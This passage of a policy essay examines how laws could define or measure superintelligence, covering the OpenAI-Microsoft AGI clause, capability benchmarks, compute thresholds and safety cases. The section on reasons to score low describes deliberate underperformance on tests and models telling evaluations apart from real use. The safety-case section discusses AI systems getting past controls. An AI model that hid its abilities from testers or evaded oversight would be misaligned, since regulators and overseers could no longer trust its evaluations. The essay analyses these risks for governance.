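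Most of these lapses are harmless, since readers understand that "AI" and "SI" refer to the same technology. The Federal Trade Commission's slip could mislead people more, because it wrote "superintelligence" as one word, the usual spelling for the hypothetical system. The headline of Giella's article does the same, although the article explains the difference. Someone who sees that spelling in a press release can't tell whether the agency is announcing a policy on spam filters or on the hypothetical system.

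Trump has since tried to extend the name beyond the government. In October he called anyone who says "artificial intelligence" the enemy, and on 28 November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The SEC had announced no such rule when IBTimes UK reported the remark. A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking, including an analysis of costs, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The rule might also require a firm with a simple forecasting program to tell shareholders that it used super intelligence, even though the SEC penalised two investment firms in 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI.

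Even without such a rule, the two vocabularies could diverge. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* notes that state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes still refer to AI. A business that works in California and sells to the federal government will need both terms.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The new name has had few consequences so far, because nobody's rights depend on it. For years, a great deal of money depended on a related term, AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

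An early declaration of AGI would benefit OpenAI and hurt Microsoft. The terms "most" and "economically valuable" gave the companies no way to settle a dispute about it. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce that it had reached AGI. The companies changed their arrangement three times.

| Terms | What could end Microsoft's rights | Who or what decides |
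|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI, as OpenAI's charter defines it | OpenAI's board |
| 2023, as reported | Also "sufficient AGI", tied to about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement |
| October 2025 | AGI, but only for some rights and payments | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it |
| April 2026 | The end of 2032 for the licence | The calendar |

The profit test was the first attempt to replace a judgement with a number. Profits are far easier to measure than intelligence, but they depend on prices and competitors as well as ability. A fairly ordinary system might earn $100 billion if it had no rivals, and a brilliant one would earn nothing if its owner gave it away.

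In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft kept the concept of AGI in their agreement, but OpenAI could no longer make the final decision about whether it had been reached. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The companies also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Confirmation by the panel would still have ended revenue sharing, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply, so the experts would have had to interpret the same vague words.

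The panel never had to rule, because on 27 April 2026 the companies announced terms that no longer mention AGI. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 however far the technology advances, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The new terms include neither a panel nor a duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). In July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again, but the main change it describes, the loss of Microsoft's exclusive rights, was already part of the April deal.

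The terms changed at a good time for Microsoft. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could have based a decision worth billions of dollars on Greg Brockman's remark in September about Astra and AGI. The remark has no effect on what the companies owe each other under the current terms.

OpenAI and Microsoft found tests for AGI that a court could apply, namely a level of profit and a date, but these tests did not measure intelligence. This does not show that AGI is impossible to define. The companies also had commercial reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. And because the panel never met, nobody knows whether its members would have agreed.

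Microsoft and OpenAI could replace AGI with a date because they mainly needed to know who would be paid and for how long. Legislators who fear that people will lose control of a superintelligence can't do the same, because that danger has no set date.

### Why a statute has to define the word

Legislators often give a word a legal meaning that differs from its public one. California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, so a state appeals court held in 2022 that bumblebees could count as fish under the state's endangered species law. Hardly anyone uses the word that way, but the court could still decide the case. Similarly, the term in Trump's order may be a misleading name for a spam filter, but an official who needs to know whether the order covers one can look up section 9401(3).

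The risk is greatest in a law that bans superintelligence without defining it. American judges usually give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, but "superintelligence" now has several. A judge could find support for taking it to mean a system that surpasses everyone at everything, a specialised medical program, or nearly any software that makes predictions. With long prison terms at stake, a court might well strike the law down as vague.

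A bill to restrict superintelligence should define the word, and its drafters should not expect a court to take a definition from a company's publicity or a press release. The changes in public usage don't show that a legal definition is impossible.

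## Whether superintelligence can be measured

A definition in a statute would help a court only if somebody could check whether a particular system met it. Researchers have built several measures that might be used for this, but most track progress towards human ability or compare AI models. They work less well above the level of the best human experts, which is where a ban on superintelligence would apply.

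### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six "Levels of AGI", which compare AI systems with human performance. Level 0 means no AI, and a level 1 ("Emerging") system is about as good as an unskilled person. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), level 2 requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, level 3 at the 90th and level 4 at the 99th, while a level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms all humans. By this standard, the general-purpose systems of around 2024 had reached only level 1.

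Morris and colleagues also classify systems as narrow or general. The version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts the chess program Stockfish at level 5, but only as a narrow system. A level 5 system that could do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, would be an "Artificial Superintelligence", but the table lists no examples. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees and use five categories instead of two. A court would need a scale of this kind, because a model that can do half of human mental work is neither narrow nor fully general.

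Percentiles are easy to understand, but they stop at 100. A system that barely beats the best person at every task gets the same rating, level 5, as one that is as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, so the rating leaves out the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition. Level 5 is also hard to verify. Testers can estimate the 50th percentile from a few hundred people, but to show that a system outperforms everyone, they would have to find the best person in the world at each task and persuade that person to take the test.

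*From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and treats this standard as similar to Morris and colleagues' top level. The two are far apart, because that level compares a system with individuals, and people working together can do much more than any one of them.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025), whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, uses tests of human mental abilities instead of percentiles. It defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human test results. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system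 that scores all 100 points is an AGI.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of information in use | 2 | 4 |
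| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and retaining them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.)

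*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, points out that under this method a developer can't pass by picking the domains its system is good at, because the theory fixes them in advance. But somebody still has to adapt the human tests to machines, choose the weights and certify the result.

The equal weights are the most disputed choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with no ability to retain new information is generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. If testers used the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), GPT-5's total would be zero because it scored zero for memory storage.

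Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure what one educated person can do, not the combined skills of all educated people, and the score can't exceed 100. An AI that matched a good graduate in every domain would tie with one that far surpassed all of humanity, so reweighting the domains would not make the score a measure of superintelligence. A superintelligence that could not process sound would score at most 90 and so would not count as an AGI.

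### Tests aimed at superintelligence

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does offer a formal test of superintelligence. A system has to beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin, which for each family is

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *q_A* and *q_H* are the average quality of the AI's work and the experts' work, *s* is the standard deviation across tasks of the gap in quality, and *n* is the number of tasks. The paper suggests *m* should be at least 2.

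A significant margin can be small. Suppose the AI leads by 1 point on average and *s* is 10 points. With 100 tasks, *m* is 1 and the system fails. With 400 similar tasks, *m* is 2 and it passes, although its lead is the same. A regulator could therefore classify a marginally better system as superintelligent just by running a longer test. The paper also requires that the system's self-improvement keep speeding up, which would exclude a system that was already far beyond people but had stopped improving.

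*ASI-Bench* (2026) measures how well AI systems do independent research, which is more specific than the superintelligence in its name. It gives them whole research projects in several fields and gradually withdraws guidance about which methods to use. This is a sensible test, but a system could do very well on it and still be poor at diplomacy.

### One model, three verdicts

Anyone who tests a model in several fields has to combine the results. In an invented example, testers compare a model with leading human experts in ten fields. A score of 100 means the model equals the experts, and the law treats 150 or more as superintelligent.

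| Field | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 |
| Programming | 300 |
| Natural science | 200 |
| Medicine | 130 |
| Law | 120 |
| Forecasting | 110 |
| Persuasion | 105 |
| Military strategy | 95 |
| Teaching | 80 |
| Comforting people in distress | 40 |

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten fields | 158 | Superintelligent |
| Level reached in a majority of fields (six) | 110 | Better than experts, but not superintelligent |
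| Weakest field | 40 | Worse than experts |

People have proposed all three rules. Hendrycks and colleagues use an average. Legg and Hutter's formula does too, but with very unequal weights. The September wording of the Sanders and Casar bill, "across most domains", requires a majority of domains. The Kardashev-style test requires success in every family of tasks, so the result depends on the system's weakest family.

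None of these rules measures danger very well. A mathematics program that scored 1,100 in its own field and 50 in the other nine would average 155, so the first rule would ban it. The third rule would permit a model that far surpassed everyone at hacking and strategy if it was weak in one field. The result of a majority rule depends on how finely somebody divides the fields, because splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics would give the mathematics program two more wins.

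Real models perform unevenly even within one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. An overall figure for "AI research" would hide this gap, and would change if the company did more monitoring and less coding.

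### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two widely used measures avoid fixed lists of human abilities. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

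$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

- *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. With α at 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model 4 units above it 98%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because harder benchmarks overlap with easier ones, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

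But scores alone can't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every α. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of one benchmark of common-sense puzzles. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers look like IQs, but an IQ of 100 is defined as the average person's score, and no point on this scale is defined by reference to people. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI calls its absolute values "meaningless by themselves". A law could forbid any model above 200, but the method gives no reason to choose 200 over 180 or 250.

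Testers could add people to the scale by giving them the same benchmarks. But most people find visual puzzles easy and advanced science questions nearly impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single number cannot describe both groups. Ho and colleagues admit that capability is not really one number. They found, for instance, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Their single number still works fairly well for comparing models with each other. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of tasks.

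### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do by how long those tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

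Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but no number of hours marks the start of superintelligence. A model with a horizon of one month has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled contractor a month, which is still within human ability. What Bostrom called a quality superintelligence would solve problems that people in practice can't, so nobody could time a person solving them. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. One model could therefore have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in another field.

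Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

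### When the tests run out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, and it then can't distinguish a good model from a better one. Epoch AI says this usually happens within one to three years. In the invented example, suppose the mathematics and programming tests had been too easy to measure any score above 200. The model's average would fall from 158 to 128, making it legal even though the model itself hadn't changed.

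Time horizons have the same problem. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites one model whose horizon could plausibly have been anything from 5 to 66 hours. The statistical method also matters more now that the best models fail few of the tasks. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

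METR published an update in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Part of the reason is cost. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 40 hours would mean paying for 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

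AI's ability is even harder to test on work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tests like these can show where AI falls short of people, but they may not work once it is ahead, because human judges could give low marks to an argument they can't follow. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a computer can check a proof that no person could have found.

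Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In October 2026 its agents completed only 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a few hours at most. But some of the gap between the benchmarks and these figures arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code could work much faster, perhaps finishing in three hours a task that takes a newcomer ten.

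### Which humans to compare with

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that on many benchmarks, "superhuman" means only that a model is more accurate than the average person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing tests for lacking robust comparisons with people.

The professionals in METR's comparison group have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the sample very small and biased towards METR's own peers. Using this group to test for superintelligence raises another problem, because people with five years' experience are good at their jobs but not the best in the world.

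The choice of people can change the result a lot. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 hours or 23. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the method is much better at showing how fast AI is improving than whether a model has crossed a fixed line.

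Suppose the law in the invented example compared the model with teams of experts, and the teams did 50% better than individuals in every field. The model's average would fall to 105 and its majority result to 73. The model would no longer be superintelligent under any of the three rules.

### Reasons to score low

So far developers have mostly wanted high scores, and Epoch AI warns that some tune their models for particular benchmarks. A legal limit would give them a reason to want low ones, especially if crossing it meant prison. A developer could lower its score without falsifying anything. When testing a model, METR has to choose the software through which the model uses tools and how much text it may produce on each task, and a developer that made these choices badly would get a lower score. It could also train the model to fail at the tested tasks. Volkswagen did something similar with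 diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

A model might also underperform on tests without its developer's help. In research summarised in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a simulated environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model would have to recognise a test before it could deliberately hide its abilities, but the research doesn't show that any of these models did hide them.

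Testers can check whether a model is failing on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning before OpenAI released the model, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Relying on such answers is reasonable when the developer cooperates, but a regulator could hardly do so with a company facing dissolution. The regulator's staff would need access to the model itself so they could choose the tools and retrain the model to see whether its scores jumped.

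### What a legal test would need

Regulators regularly use imperfect measures, so imprecision alone is no reason to give up on measuring AI. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs an English test for pilots and air traffic controllers that doesn't depend on a complete theory of what it means to know English. It publishes evidence of how well the test works, including its limits, and leaves licensing decisions to national authorities. Similarly, nearly every American state makes it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although tolerance varies and some people drive badly below that level.

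These tests do have qualities that most AI benchmarks lack. Blood alcohol has a physical unit, and a second laboratory can check the result. *AI Measurement Science* observes that people often build AI benchmarks without formally establishing their validity (whether they measure what they are supposed to), their reliability (whether repeated tests agree) or their calibration. Older models' scores can also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds new data to its index. That is harmless in research, but if a criminal limit were based on such an index, a legal model could become illegal because somebody had tested a different one.

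In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Florida could not treat an IQ cut-off as exact, because IQ scores have a margin of error. The state would not consider further evidence that a prisoner was intellectually disabled, and therefore exempt from execution, unless he had scored 70 or below. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71. The case concerned cruel and unusual punishment, so it wouldn't control a case about AI, but the reasoning applies to any severe penalty that depends on a test score.

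Suppose a law set its limit at a time horizon of 40 hours, and a model's true horizon probably lay between 5 and 66 hours, as in the case that Lee cites. A reporting duty could apply because the horizon might exceed 40 hours, and a mistake would mean some extra paperwork for the company. But no prosecutor could prove beyond reasonable doubt that the horizon exceeded the limit.

| | Reporting duty | Criminal penalty |
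|---|---|---|
| Margin of error | The top of the range crosses the limit | The bottom of the range crosses the limit |
| Fields, weights and comparison group | The regulator can revise them as tests improve | Fixed and public before training starts |
| Repeat tests | One competent test | An independent laboratory gets the same result |
| Deliberate low scores | The developer explains how it tested | The regulator runs its own tests |
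| Link to harm | A plausible warning sign | Good evidence that systems above the limit are dangerous |

The link to harm would be the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers could connect blood alcohol with accidents because they had records of many thousands of crashes. No such records exist for people losing control of a superintelligence. But testers can directly observe whether a model breaks into a protected computer, copies itself to another machine or disables the software that monitors it.

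## Whether laws can use substitutes for the concept

The laws on advanced AI already in force in Europe and California single out models trained with a great deal of computing power and don't mention superintelligence. Other proposals rely on a particular ability, evidence from the developer or an agency's judgement. Any of these tests would let a legislature act without defining superintelligence, but each would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

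| Substitute | What somebody measures | Who decides | Covers too much | Covers too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Legislators set the number and the developer counts | Big but harmless models | Efficient models, and small ones that think for a long time |
| Capability trigger | What a model can do | Whoever runs the tests | Useful models that program well | Abilities that nobody looked for |
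| Developer's proof | The strength of an argument | Whoever reviews it | Safe systems that nobody can yet show to be safe | Persuasive arguments that are wrong |
| Agency's decision | Whatever the agency chooses | Officials or licensed verifiers | Systems that officials dislike for other reasons | Systems the agency has no time or wish to examine |

Most bills combine several of these.

### Counting operations

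A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, using a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

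$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then *N* counts only those. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, so its 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Someone who counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10^25.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Covers the 9 × 10^24 model? |
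|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework and incident reports, mainly for companies with over $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Much the same as in California | No |
| Sanders and Casar bill | 10^25 | A pause until a regulator has made rules | No |
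| MIRI's 2025 draft treaty | 10^24 | A ban | Yes |

Training the example model on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations. In Europe, its developer would then have to notify the European Commission, but could argue that the model poses no unusual risk. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the developer would have to stop.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using compute thresholds to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but they would not let a threshold alone determine what a developer must do. More compute has generally produced more capable models, outsiders can check a developer's figure against the chips it used, and most universities and small companies fall below the threshold, so they don't have to do anything. The EU's rule fits their advice better than the Sanders and Casar pause does. MIRI's researchers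 could reply that a closer look doesn't help until somebody knows how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

To make the ban enforceable, the proposed treaty would also forbid more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s working at a realistic speed perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, and a smaller, unmonitored cluster would need longer.

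Several laws add a revenue test. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that an early federal draft used the same $500 million threshold as California, which would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Although revenue is a good guide to which companies can afford lawyers, it is a poor guide to which might build something dangerous. A company like Safe Superintelligence, with nothing yet to sell, would not have been covered. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 closes this gap by also covering companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). The framework also weakens David Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic wanted, since a startup that adapted a model of that size would have to meet either the revenue or the spending test before any duties applied.

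### Better algorithms, distillation and computation at use

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the year-old Falcon model, which had 180 billion.

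*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), another paper led by Anson Ho, estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Training a leading model now takes roughly 10^27 operations. If the trend held, a developer could match that model with 10^26 operations after 27 months, and with 10^25 after about four and a half years. The estimated halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold reduction might take anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

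Newer work suggests that small models improve more slowly than this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the earlier estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. Their experiments on small models and other published results explained a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get bigger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This supports a low limit like MIRI's, because developers confined to small models would benefit less from such ideas. Another idea as important as the transformer could still appear, which is one reason MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well as training, though inspectors would find research much harder to monitor than data centres.

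Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, lets a small model acquire some of the abilities of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to retrain several smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters then solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 1.7 × 10^20 operations, hundreds of times less than MIRI's limit on further training. New York's legislature tried to address this problem in a bill it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the process cost more than $5 million, but DeepSeek's small model would have cost far less.

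A model can also do better without more training compute if it generates more text before it answers or tries a problem many times. Each token takes about 2*N* operations to produce, so the example model could generate 45 trillion tokens with the compute used to train it. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI found in 2023 that developers could often cut training compute by a factor of ten without losing performance if they used 10 to 100 times as much compute to run the model. A company that stopped training just short of 10^25 operations might therefore get the performance of a 10^26 model on the problems it cared about most, although doing this for every customer would take too much compute.

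Better methods let dangerous models fall below a threshold, and harmless models can also end up above it as chips get cheaper. American export controls on computers had this second problem in the 1990s. They began at 195 million theoretical operations a second, and the government had to update the limit six times within a decade, according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. They found that a limit set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. That limit might suit a reporting duty, but it would be useless for a ban because it would rise with each larger run that the ban was meant to prevent.

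### Automated AI research as a trigger

A capability trigger imposes duties based on what a model can do. Automated AI research is an obvious candidate because it could lead to superintelligence under almost any definition. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not yet reached recursive self-improvement. A useful trigger has to take effect before that point.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed such a trigger in August 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first specify what level of research automation is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Because they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh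 the drawbacks, they want measures that have few drawbacks if automated research never arrives, don't put more careful companies at a disadvantage, and apply only to work that could do serious and irreversible harm.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. Suppose the trigger is a model that can do 90% of a laboratory's research work. If *p* is the share of the work that AI does and *s* is how many times faster than people it does that share, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

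$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

When *p* is 0.9, research goes 5.3 times as fast if AI works ten times as fast as people, but only 1.8 times as fast if AI works twice as fast. The same trigger could therefore mark a modest gain or a large one, even before accounting for the time researchers spend waiting for chips.

A law could measure the speed of research directly. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, used this measure for its highest level of risk from self-improvement. One way a company could reach that level was by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. This test is concrete, but a company that had sustained the pace for three months would already have produced about three generations.

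A vaguer trigger does less damage if it only requires a report. Fist and colleagues describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require reports on an internal model that has, unprompted, "demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Companies could argue for months about what "materially" means, but a cautious company could file the report anyway.

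California is considering a cap on an input, the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that the governor's recommendations would let the state set such a limit. The legislature has not yet acted on them. The cap would cover computing power used to run models, which training thresholds ignore. The law would have to specify whether it covers only the chips running the AI systems that do the research or also the much larger number that might run their experiments. A company could also have employees formally approve each experiment and then claim that people were doing the research.

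For now, only the companies can see how much of their research AI does. Fist and colleagues want them to publish far more about it, but would require disclosure only on matters such as risk management and safety incidents. A government that used AI's role in research as a legal trigger would need more information than that. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would provide one source by requiring companies to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI.

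### Safety cases

Regulators in other industries often require the operator to show that a system is safe. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The law doesn't need to define a dangerous platform, because the operator has to identify the hazards, explain what it has done about them and defend its conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

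In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that an AI developer could make into four kinds:

- The system is too weak to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to cause one, but the controls around it would prevent this.
- It could get past the controls, but it would not try to.
- Credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

The claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous is the easiest to test, but it becomes harder to make as models improve, and the developer of a superintelligence could not honestly make it. Controls also become less convincing once a system is cleverer than the people who designed them. The developer would then have to argue that the system has good intentions, which takes knowledge of a model's goals that nobody yet has, or rely on AI advisers whose intentions are also in question. A requirement to provide a safety case therefore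 gets harder to meet as a system approaches superintelligence, without anyone having to identify the point at which it arrives.

A safety case can also be well presented and wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had missed the main dangers, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a long record of safe flying must be safe. AI companies could easily make the same assumption about a new model after years of releasing others without disaster. The opposite error, as Dean Ball complained, is to keep a harmless system off the market because its developer can't prove that it isn't dangerous.

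Anthony Aguirre's wording of September 2026 would require something close to a safety case, but exempts systems well below the frontier. If "the frontier" means whatever the best models can do at the time, a model that needs a safety case this year could be exempt in two years even if its abilities hadn't changed. A drafter could avoid this by defining the frontier as what the best models could do on a stated date.

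### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that mixes proof by the developer with outside testing. Its details appear in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
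3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Somebody could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The waiting period is the most original of these substitutes for a definition. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to nine months. If AI research then became so automated that a generation took one month, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four. The rule therefore has more effect as recursive self-improvement gets closer, and officials can check compliance by counting days.

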